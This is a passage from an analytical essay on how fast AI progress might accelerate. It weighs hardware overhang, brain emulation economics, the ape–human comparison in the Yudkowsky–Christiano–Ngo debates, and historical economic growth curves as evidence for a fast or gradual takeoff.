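Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked how the speed of a takeoff depends on what holds AI back. Sandberg summarised the answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If computing power is the constraint, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as a leading project can afford to run it. Little computing power will be left for extra copies, so growth will at first be about as fast as hardware growth. If software is the constraint, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they can immediately use the spare computing power, called a hardware overhang, to run many copies of the AI, or fast ones.

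Sandberg and Bostrom found that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the type of computer. If that continued for 15 years after hardware became good enough for one emulation, the overhang would be large, because the same money would buy enough computing power to run between about 220 and 11,000 emulations. Sandberg concluded that AI which arrives early should take off gradually, and that it's hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. He added that emulation could have an overhang too, if neuroscience turned out to be the hard part. The 2025 survey found that data is the bottleneck, which suggests that neuroscience has turned out to be the hard part.

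The same post argues against counting on large numbers of researchers. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten, because some ideas depend on earlier ideas and some experiments depend on earlier results. Copying a researcher doesn't remove that limit, but running the researcher faster shortens the wait for ideas, so speed is worth more than numbers in this respect.

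Today's AI has features of both cases. Companies train their leading models on about as much hardware as they can afford, which points to a gradual takeoff. But training a model takes far more computation than running it once. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A model with 175 billion weights needs roughly 350 billion operations to write one token (a word or part of a word), so the same amount of computation would let a million copies each write a token a second for almost two years. A company that finishes training a capable AI researcher therefore already owns the hardware to run a large population of them, even if the software was found without delay.

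### Hanson's economy of emulations

Robin Hanson starts from the same premise but expects emulations to make the economy grow extremely fast without any one system or laboratory pulling far ahead of the rest.

The growth would come from turning labour into something factories can make. A firm that doubles its machines but not its workers usually gets less than twice the output, and a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. If workers are software, their number can grow as fast as the supply of computers. Suppose an emulation earns enough in four weeks to pay for the hardware to run another one. If the owners reinvest everything, the workforce doubles every four weeks and grows about 8,000-fold in a year. Hanson forecast roughly this pace in his debate with Yudkowsky.

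Hanson expects no runaway leader, mostly for economic reasons. An emulation starts with the abilities of the person scanned, so the first company to own one gains a worker rather than a superhuman mind. The company still has to buy chips, power and software from other companies, which also sell to its rivals. If improvements come as many small advances across the economy, everyone's capacity grows together.

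Hanson's conclusion is reasonable if useful discoveries are small and leak quickly. But if a few of them are large and easy to hide, one group could get far ahead. When the workforce doubles every four weeks, a rival twelve weeks behind has an eighth as many workers as the leader. The leader could also have its emulations look for a different kind of AI that is easier to improve, as Chalmers suggests they might, and keep the result secret. We can't infer how large discoveries would be, or how quickly they would leak, from the fact that emulation is possible.

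### Byrnes's argument for a sudden discovery

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain is proof of a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. His argument does not require anyone to scan a brain.

Byrnes points out that the human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same layered structure. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The brain's design also has to fit into a fairly small genome, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that is missing from large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.

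Byrnes's estimates are far more extreme than those of most people who expect a rapid takeoff. He guesses that someone with the right algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. Once the new approach began to do impressive things, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions for the same step. He expects the change from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent to take two years at most and possibly no time at all. His forecast doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because he thinks an AI that was excellent at AI research would already be excellent at everything else.

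Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because of how such an AI would learn. Language models get a quick start by imitating human writing, but he compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The new AI would have to reach human understanding from nothing, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything that language models can't. After that, 100,000 neuroscience papers would be available to help fill in the details.

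In the most detailed reply to the essay, a commenter accepts that a better algorithm may exist but expects its early versions to be inefficient. If one of them needed a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, a company could still run it on a huge cluster. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Simple ideas can also take years to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which took many years of work. AlphaZero is weaker support than it looks, because the commenter estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

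Another commenter argues that because evolution makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts, perhaps twenty, that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers might therefore find them one at a time. Byrnes answers that an algorithm with only some of the parts would do no better than existing language models, so nobody would take much notice until it was nearly complete. That would explain why the public might be surprised, but it doesn't show that the last few parts would be easy to find. A third commenter partly supports Byrnes by comparing the algorithm to a steam engine. Inventors developed the steam engine in useful stages, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the final piece is in place.

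AI may also already have much of what Byrnes thinks is missing. One reply quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes the popular claim that people learn to drive in thirty hours, because they have already spent about two decades learning about the world.

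The claim about the gaming card is the least secure part of the argument. Sandberg and Bostrom collected estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10¹² operations a second, scaled up from the retina, to 10²⁸, based on tiny structures inside neurons. Byrnes's argument requires the true figure to be near the bottom of that range. He also predicted that language models would remain research aids, comparable to search engines and programming libraries. This already looks doubtful, given how much of Anthropic's research is now done by AI. An undiscovered algorithm may still exist, but if language models help to find it, they will have changed the world before it arrives.

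### What carries over to present AI

The five questions help separate what the brain contributes to this argument from what the computer contributes. Of the things that are supposed to carry over, only the ability to do research is a fact about brains. That ability comes from the brain's structure and the way it learns, and a successful emulation would have both by construction. Present AI systems resemble brains only loosely, and nobody has established that they learn in the same way, so evidence that they can do research has to come from watching them do it.

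Present AI systems already have the advantages of copying, speed and editing, because these come from being software and don't require brain emulation. A company can load one trained model onto thousands of machines, and every copy starts with everything the model learned in training, whereas each human expert has to be trained from scratch. Language models also write much faster than people do. Developers can retrain a model, compare the new version with the old one on thousands of tasks and go back if it is worse, which they could not do with a human employee. Present models may be easier to improve than an emulation, because engineers designed the training process and can change it.

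Two differences could cancel these advantages. The cost of computation limits how many copies a company can run and how fast, and slow experiments limit how much the copies achieve. Present AI systems also have more uneven skills than emulations would. An emulated scientist would have all of a scientist's skills, including a sense of which projects are worth a year's work, but an AI system may be superb at some parts of the job and poor at others. All copies of that system would have the same weaknesses.

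For the last of the five questions, the brain gives a possibility and a bound, but not a rate of AI progress. It shows that human-level research is physically possible and needs no more than about 20 watts and the space inside a skull, although engineers may not be able to match that for a long time. The 31-second year is a speed of thought, and nobody has the hardware to reach it.

Companies have had fast, copyable language models for years, and for most of that time the models contributed little to AI research because they weren't good enough at it. As the models improve, a company can put thousands of copies to work at each new level of ability, whether or not anyone simulates a brain.

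## Testing the argument from the gap between animals and humans

Thousands of copies of an AI researcher will achieve much more if each improvement to the underlying model brings a large gain in ability. Many people who expect a rapid takeoff think improvements will have this effect, and their main evidence is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have broadly similar brains and diverged recently by the standards of evolution, yet humans have landed on the Moon while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites. If a modest change to an ape's brain could produce such a large difference in ability, perhaps a modest change to an AI system could produce a similar one.

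### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the fullest version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He says the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Herrmann, Call and colleagues, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), put it at roughly three times the size of a great ape's. The ratio of neurons is similar, at about 86 billion in a human to 28 billion in a chimpanzee. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) dates the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to about six million years ago.

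Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap between animals and humans to better algorithms, meaning changes in how the brain processes information, rather than to brain size. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an early ancestor's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, it would probably have happened much sooner. The changes in algorithms can't have been a complete redesign, though, because human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and probably many small adjustments.

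Evolution found these changes by a crude method. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading, and in a population of 500,000 it takes about 875 generations. Engineers can plan ahead and copy a good idea the day they hear of it. Yudkowsky infers that they should find improvements more easily than evolution did, and that an AI that improves itself should go faster still.

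He also looks for signs that intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises. By his dates, the change from *Australopithecus*, an early member of the human line, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only 1.8 million. He admits that these intervals depend on which fossils one picks. He also thinks competition among our ancestors depended increasingly on intelligence, so selection for it may have been much stronger in the later period. That would make the later gains less impressive, but it wouldn't show that intelligence was getting harder to improve.

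His most original evidence comes from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour saving the energy, and brains would shrink. But they grew about fourfold. Better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

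This is good evidence against the pessimistic view that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. Getting from an ape to a physicist didn't take a brain a hundred times larger. But Yudkowsky concedes that we can learn very little from it about how large the returns were. Extra intelligence may also have helped our ancestors for reasons that have no counterpart in research. If everyone competes for the same mates, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a large advantage, but an AI gets no such advantage from being slightly better at predicting the shapes of proteins.

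Human intelligence could have been a fluke. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so its appearance on Earth doesn't show that it was likely. Yudkowsky answers that if intelligent life required several very improbable steps, those steps should be spread roughly evenly over the history of the planets where it evolved. The few million years between ape and human, out of several billion, are too short for one of them. An improbable step may well have come earlier, before mice evolved, but the change from ape to human was probably about as easy as its speed suggests.

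### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky also offers a picture that many people find more persuasive than the arithmetic. People usually imagine intelligence on a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. AI has spent most of its history below the bottom of that scale, so it looked stuck. Yudkowsky proposes a longer scale that starts with a rock and passes through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees before reaching humans, who all sit close together near the top. An AI that moved up this scale at a steady pace would look unimpressive for decades and then pass all humans in a short time.

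But the scale has no units, so the distance between people depends on what is measured. People are very close together in anatomy, and the mathematician John von Neumann's brain doesn't seem to have been much bigger than anyone else's. They are extremely far apart in what they contribute to science, as Yudkowsky himself says of von Neumann. How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on which of these distances it has to cover. Chess programs took thirty years to cross it, from first winning tournament games against amateurs in 1967 to beating the world champion in a match in 1997.

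AI hasn't gained abilities in the order that animals did, either. In an online discussion of Codex, an early AI system for writing computer programs (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky pointed out that primates couldn't write code as well as Codex when they began to think deeply. Codex could do things that no chimpanzee can but lacked abilities that every mouse has. No AI system has ever been at chimpanzee level overall, so nobody can measure how long AI takes to get from there to human level.

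### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, offered a different explanation of the gap, which changed many people's minds. He accepts that humans pulled away from other apes very quickly, but argues that natural selection among the ancestors of chimpanzees favoured whatever helped an individual ape have more surviving offspring, not the ability to do science, design tools or build up a culture. A large and easy improvement in technological ability could therefore have been available for millions of years without being selected for. Once selection began to favour it, progress was fast because so much easy improvement remained.

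Selection also acts mainly on individuals, while many of the benefits of intelligence go to groups. An ape that teaches a useful skill to the next generation may get almost nothing in return. Nor does selection favor a trait for benefits that will arrive a thousand generations later. AI developers, by contrast, pay for usefulness at every stage. If some change would make their systems much more useful, they should adopt an early, clumsy version as soon as it is worthwhile. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

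He also makes a point about probability, which some invented numbers make clearer. Suppose someone is 20% confident that intelligence naturally comes in jumps, which would have made a jump in human evolution certain. Suppose they also think that if intelligence doesn't naturally come in jumps, a change in selection still had a 50% chance of producing one. Learning that the jump happened then raises their confidence from 20% to 33%. If they put that chance at only 10%, their confidence rises to 71%. So the ape comparison can be strong evidence only for someone who finds Christiano's alternative implausible.

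Yudkowsky does find it implausible, or at least too convenient. He agrees that progress should look somewhat different when engineers aim at general ability. But he argues that evolution produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape. Those genes were selected for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet they were enough for building nuclear reactors. He takes this as a fact about which minds are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. In his view, some small change in a mind's design opens up a huge range of subjects at once, and AI researchers could come across it too. He thinks Christiano shows only that AI might avoid a jump and then treats smooth progress as the default.

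That criticism is partly fair. Christiano's explanation removes a reason to expect a jump in AI, but it doesn't give a reason to expect smooth progress. That reason has to come from the record of other technologies. Yudkowsky's inference also has a gap. A small change can have huge effects, but AI researchers might get most of the benefit earlier by some clumsier route. Yudkowsky said it was "very plausibly true" that AI could become general while it was otherwise weaker than a chimpanzee's brain, but he denied that several years would then have to pass before it became dangerous.

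Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views were closer to each other than to most other people's. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano imagined a rapid takeoff without a discontinuity, in which AI doubles the speed of AI research as a whole, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. He was also far from certain that there would be no discontinuity. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

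Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would come first, then slightly less poor ones, and that they would greatly affect the speed of programming well before any AI could transform the world. Coding assistants improved in roughly that way between 2021 and 2026. This supports his view of progress toward human-level AI, but it doesn't rule out a later jump, which Yudkowsky said he was more confident about.

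### Ngo's rejoinder

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. Ngo focused on culture, because nearly all intellectual work builds on what other people have found out. Christiano is right only if two claims are true. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but evolution passed them over for lack of selection pressure. The second is that AI developers will not pass over simple and powerful changes in the same way. Ngo gave the first a probability of 50% and the second 30%, and stressed that both figures were rough.

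His doubt about chimpanzees is that culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time. On average, the skill reaches about ten learners before one of them gets it wrong. At 95% it reaches twenty, and at 99% it reaches a hundred, so a nine-point rise in accuracy makes the skill last ten times as long. Culture could therefore suddenly become useful to an animal whose memory and attention were slowly improving. In that case, the jump came from the nature of the problem, and something similar might happen with AI.

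This mechanism treats all skills as equally hard to copy, but catching a fish is easier to learn by watching than building a house is. As copying improves, the easy skills would start to persist first and the hard ones later, so culture as a whole might grow gradually. Ngo answered that skills depend on each other. If building a house requires ten other skills and a learner picks up each one correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting all ten is 35%, compared with 60% if the learner picks up each one 95% of the time. Dependence between skills makes the rise steeper, but not necessarily abrupt.

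In the thought experiment that comes closest to capturing the disagreement, Ngo imagines breeding monkeys for many thousands of generations, always choosing the ones that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. They might advance steadily, or they might stay roughly where they were for a long time and then advance rapidly. Christiano's argument implies steady progress, while Ngo leaned slightly towards the late, rapid advance. Nobody can run the experiment, so both answers are guesses, as is much of this debate.

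Ngo's case against AI developers is stronger. Researchers can ignore a good idea for years, as many did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book on the subject in 1969. If computing power keeps getting cheaper in the meantime, a hardware overhang builds up. Developers also can't always train a system for the ability they want, so they train it on what they can measure and hope that other abilities follow. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned to predict text, and its skill at translation or arithmetic was a by-product. Similarly, an ape's brain evolved to handle other apes and turned out to be capable of physics.

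One objection to Ngo is that he changed the subject from what evolution selected for to how good it was at finding things. Christiano's argument requires only that developers judge systems by how useful they are, which even mediocre developers do. Ngo replied that these are two descriptions of the same failure, since culture did eventually help humans to reproduce, and evolution missed it for a long time. The objection is right that developers won't deliberately neglect usefulness, but they can still overlook the idea that would produce useful systems.

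Recent history gives some support to both. In 2024 companies began large-scale training of language models to reason at length before answering. The idea was fairly simple, brought large gains in mathematics and programming, and could arguably have come sooner, which fits Ngo's picture of an overlooked improvement. But several companies had their own versions within months, and early versions were useful but not overwhelming. An animal that lacks one crucial ability dies, whereas Ngo noted that an unbalanced AI system still earns money because people can do the parts of a job it does badly.

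If both of Christiano's conditions have to hold, and they are independent, Ngo's numbers give Christiano's reply only a 15% chance of working. Ngo didn't conclude that Yudkowsky is 85% likely to be right, and said he had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. A failed rebuttal leaves the original argument as strong or weak as it was before. The two conditions also aren't independent, because developers are more likely to miss useful improvements if those improvements come suddenly.

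### Two-year-olds and apes

Ngo's focus on culture has support from psychology. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans are born much better than other apes at learning from each other, but not at everything, and most of their other advantages come from knowledge that earlier generations built up. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the mental skills that set humans apart.

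Herrmann and colleagues tested the idea on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children could talk but hadn't had any schooling. Each participant did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward after someone moved it, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The others were social, such as following a person's gaze, copying a solution, or working out what someone had tried and failed to do.

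On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead of the chimpanzees on both kinds of task. Chimpanzees also beat the children at some physical tasks, including the one with the stick.

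The result is striking, but the study has two limitations. A human experimenter tested every participant, so the apes had to read the signals of another species, although they had all grown up around people. The children were also only two and a half, and equal scores at that age don't show that an adult human without schooling would reason about the physical world no better than an adult chimpanzee.

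The tests may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as apes. The 2020 study of ravens, whose brains are far smaller, had a similar result. Brain size may matter less than people assume, or the tasks may miss the abilities that larger brains provide. If the tasks miss those abilities, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence. The physical tasks did separate chimpanzees from orangutans, so they can detect some differences.

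The timing of human history is better evidence for the hypothesis. Humans had modern brains long before they had farms. Farming is about 10,000 years old and industry about 200, so most of what now separates human life from chimpanzee life appeared in the last 0.2% of the time since the two lines split. Knowledge was the main thing that grew during that period, although genes kept changing too. Yudkowsky cites a claim that they changed up to a hundred times faster than before, but much of that change may have affected skin colour or the ability to digest milk and wheat.

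### Two curves through the same two brains

Given the same evidence about brains, the cultural explanation leads to a very different forecast for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that human societies are 1,000 times as good as groups of chimpanzees at solving new technical problems. Two simple models can explain this difference.

In the smooth model, ability depends only on the number of neurons and grows as roughly the sixth power of that number, so going from 28 billion to 86 billion neurons multiplies ability by 1,000. In the threshold model, ability is proportional to the number of neurons, but a species with more than 60 billion can accumulate knowledge, which multiplies its ability by a further 326.

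| Neurons | Ability in the smooth model | Ability in the threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 28 billion (chimpanzee) | 1 | 1 |
| 50 billion (a species in between) | 36 | 1.8 |
| 86 billion (human) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 95 billion (10% more than human) | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| 264 billion (three times human) | 1,000,000 | 3,100 |

Both models fit chimpanzees and humans exactly, but their predictions differ for every other case, including the one that matters for AI. If tripling size again brings another thousandfold gain, a company that triples its computing power gets an AI far beyond human ability. If the thousandfold gain came from crossing a threshold that AI has already crossed, the company gets a threefold improvement.

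Studying a species with 50 billion neurons could show which of the two models is right, but all the likely candidates are extinct, and their stone tools are a poor substitute for testing their abilities. Differences among living people count against the simplest version of the smooth model, which predicts that someone with 25% more neurons would be four times as able. Yudkowsky reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between brain size and measured intelligence. Elephants are also a problem for this model because they have about 250 billion neurons, although most of these are in the cerebellum, which is best known for controlling movement.

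Yudkowsky could accept all this, since he credits algorithms more than size. He could again use the smooth model by replacing the number of neurons with the quality of the algorithm. But nobody can measure the quality of a brain's algorithm, so that version of the model fits almost any evidence.

### Has AI already had this gain?

The first human ancestors who could build on other people's knowledge had almost none to build on. Language models, by contrast, learn from a large part of everything that people have written down, and developers have always selected them for using it well. If the human jump happened because a new ability to learn from others combined with a rapidly growing stock of knowledge, AI won't repeat it in that form, because language models have had a large stock to learn from since the start.

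In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope makes a related argument against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI systems will suddenly start gaining abilities much faster than training had provided them, as humans did after evolution had produced their brains. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, but humans found a way to pass it on. Pope argues that this made human progress so much faster than evolution, and that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate.

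Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wrote that the ability to accumulate knowledge may have been a one-time gain, but that humans may be only 1% of the way past that threshold. They pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, whereas thousands of copies of Einstein that could share their thoughts directly would be much further past it. The printing press is a reason to take this seriously, since it improved the sharing of knowledge long after speech and writing developed, and an industrial revolution followed.

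He also answered his own reply by suggesting that the first 1% might be worth more than the other 99%. A thousand people who can share a little of what they know might outdo a hundred million who can share nothing, even if a thousand who share everything would not outdo a hundred million who share a little.

Present AI systems already have part of this further gain, because all copies of a model share what it learned in training. But what one copy works out during a job doesn't normally reach the others unless someone trains them on it or puts it where they can read it. Better ways of pooling that experience could bring a real improvement, though it would be surprising if it were as large as the step from having no culture to having one, because developers can already move the most useful results into the next model.

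A larger gain could come from new knowledge. Until recently, AI systems mostly absorbed what people had discovered. When AI systems make discoveries and later systems learn from those discoveries, knowledge can grow faster than human teaching ever allowed. This is the best remaining parallel with human culture. But it is the same process as recursive self-improvement, and we can't infer from the history of apes how strong that feedback loop will be.

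### Search, mind and effects

People on different sides of this debate often talk about different things, so it helps to separate the process that searches for a mind, the mind it finds, and the effects of that mind on the world.

| Level | Human evolution | AI | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search process | Natural selection | Training, and developers' choices about what to train | Do developers select for useful ability all along? |
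| Resulting mind | The human brain | The trained model | Can a small change make a mind far more general? |
| Effects | Farming, industry, spaceflight | Research and economic output | Do large effects need a long build-up? |

Christiano's reply is about the search process, and even there it works better for the industry than for a single training run. He accepts that a model can gain an ability abruptly in training, but denies that this happens to the field as a whole, where many developers compare many models. Ngo's worry about poor measurement applies to the industry as well as to a single run, because a whole industry can use the same bad test.

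Yudkowsky's central claim is about minds, so a difference between the search processes can't refute it. But his favourite comparison relates minds to their effects. He told Christiano that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery and far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. This shows that similar designs can produce very different results, but not that the missing 5% made a single mind vastly more intelligent, because the human effect also includes thousands of years of other people's work. The cultural intelligence hypothesis offers an explanation for this gap between chimpanzees and humans.

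### How far the comparison goes

The argument holds that a modest improvement to a mind can bring an enormous gain, as it did in humans, and that the same should be true of AI. The human gain probably came from a combination of better brains and accumulated culture, though nobody knows the proportions. AI has a version of both, since developers keep improving the models and the models learn from human culture. But two differences could cancel the effect. AI developers reward useful ability much earlier than evolution did, and AI systems had the benefit of human culture from the beginning.

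Yudkowsky tried to estimate a rough rate of progress. He wrote that if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach the level of modern humans. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to produce modern humans, so by his reasoning the last step should be comparatively easy.

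The inference works only if the same things are hard for engineers as were for evolution, and with AI they haven't been. Computers could do algebra before they could recognise a cat, and language models wrote passable essays before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. Yudkowsky said that if the last step proved slow, he would conclude that engineers had matched the abilities of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its mind. That is close to what happened with language models, so we can't use the fossil record to estimate how much work is left.

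The gap between animals and humans shows that a mind can go from making stone tools to designing spacecraft without a hundredfold increase in hardware, so a large gain in AI need not depend on new chip factories. But we can't use six million years of evolution to estimate how soon such a gain will come, or how much one improvement to an AI model will help with the next.

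## Testing the argument from past jumps in growth and technology

Economic history might supply the rate of progress that the comparison with apes does not. Economists have estimates of population and output in 5000 BC, whereas nobody can measure how able *Homo erectus* was. People who expect a rapid takeoff extend the long-run acceleration of economic growth into the future, and they also point to individual technologies that improved suddenly.

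### Hanson's growth modes

When Robin Hanson compared machine intelligence with the arrival of farming and industry, he had figures to go with the comparison. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He treated history as a series of modes. In each mode output doubles at a fixed interval, until a faster mode takes over. His preferred model has three:

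| Mode | Output doubles every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

World output took about 15 years to double when Hanson wrote, rather than 6.3 years, because in this model the change from farming to industry was still under way.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that there will be one and that its speed-up will resemble an earlier one. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the earlier speed-ups of 246 and 144 gives new doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate the date, he assumes that industry will last for about as many doublings as an earlier mode. Output doubled about nine times under foraging and between seven and eight times under farming. It has already doubled more than nine times under industry, so by that count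 the next mode is overdue. Hanson also considers an older mode, the growth of animal brains, which lasted for 16 doublings. If industry lasts for the same number, the next mode arrives around 2072.

A second model in the same paper fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It splits the industrial era in two, which adds much smaller speed-ups to the record. The next doubling time could then be from about 2.6 weeks to four years.

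Hanson tested both models on data that stopped in 1900. The second model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The second model's success is impressive, but predicting further industrial growth from data up to 1900 doesn't show that anyone can predict a new mode.

Ten years later, Hanson gave rounder figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He put the speed-ups at 250 and 60 and the economy's doubling time at 15 years, and concluded that the economy would soon double every week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months.

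A larger problem is that two speed-ups are very little evidence. If Hanson is right that every speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, the chance that a third falls between the first two is one in three. The next mode, if there is one, would therefore probably fall above or below his range.

### A curve with no modes

The economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration without separate modes. A larger population should produce more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. Better technology then feeds a larger population. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer concluded that for most of history the growth rate of population should have been proportional to its size, and found that the data fit this prediction. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with each other, those with larger initial populations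 later had faster growth in technology and population.

If the growth rate is proportional to size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 three researchers fitted such a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a few years of the forecast's publication.

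David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, updated this approach with modern statistical methods. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) adds random shocks, so that in some versions of history a plague or a bad climate delays growth by centuries. Using world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. In his model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

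Roodman reads the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, not as a literal forecast. Output might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. In one of his simulations, explosive growth uses up natural resources, and output quickly falls to zero.

The date depends heavily on which data he uses. Adding rough estimates that go back to a million BC moves it to 2041 or 2060, depending on how many recent years he includes. Using population instead of output moves it to 2175. The model fails for income per person, because its median path reaches infinity before 6600 BC.

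Growth since 1960 has also fallen increasingly far below the model's predictions. On a smooth curve that goes to infinity in 2047, output would have grown by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, but it grew by less than a third. The model still gives a chance of around 1 in 10⁶⁹ that growth never explodes. That figure makes sense only if the model is exactly right, and Roodman says the model leaves a lot out.

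Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the past 10,000. He gives a good explanation for this slowdown: people had fewer children as they became richer (the demographic transition), so extra output stopped producing extra people, which broke Kremer's loop.

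### Thin data and one-off events

All these curves depend on poor figures for the distant past. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC and found that they seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Other data sets offer little independent support because their compilers copy from one another. Angus Maddison, the main authority on historical incomes, relied heavily on the same book for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Roodman's output series for the years before 1500 is mostly population multiplied by a guess at income.

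A 50% error in one population estimate is enough to change the conclusion. The series that Hanson adapted from DeLong (1998) has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and about every 1,130 years between then and 1500, so growth sped up. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed down.

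Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that the rise continued an older trend. It may have been a one-off change. Foragers could not accumulate much property, and farmers depended on muscle, wind and wood and had no organised research. Once those limits were gone, growth could rise to a new level and stay there. When Garfinkel fitted a curve to population before 1700, the data were consistent with both steady growth and an acceleration almost as strong as the one Roodman found.

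Paul Christiano accepted much of this in a reply. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but pointed out that removing them also removes some of the best evidence against steady acceleration. That leaves slow growth in the very distant past and a clear acceleration after 1500, where the data are better. He also thought that a story with several separate revolutions needs more assumptions than a single noisy trend, because if seven things changed at once when industry arrived, its proponents have to explain why they changed together.

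In the same discussion, Roodman noted that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy, but a much weaker tendency would still send output to infinity in a finite time. He added that a history of separate revolutions does not rule out an explosion. If Hanson's next growth mode doubles output every two weeks, the one after it could arrive within months and be faster still. Roodman still gave significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are over.

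Garfinkel's criticism of the data is convincing, and nobody in the exchange really disputed it. But it leaves us not knowing how ancient economies grew, which doesn't show that their growth was steady. Christiano summed up the historical evidence for a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", and he thought even that was a large change of view for anyone who assumes the future will resemble the recent past.

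### One history, several forecasts

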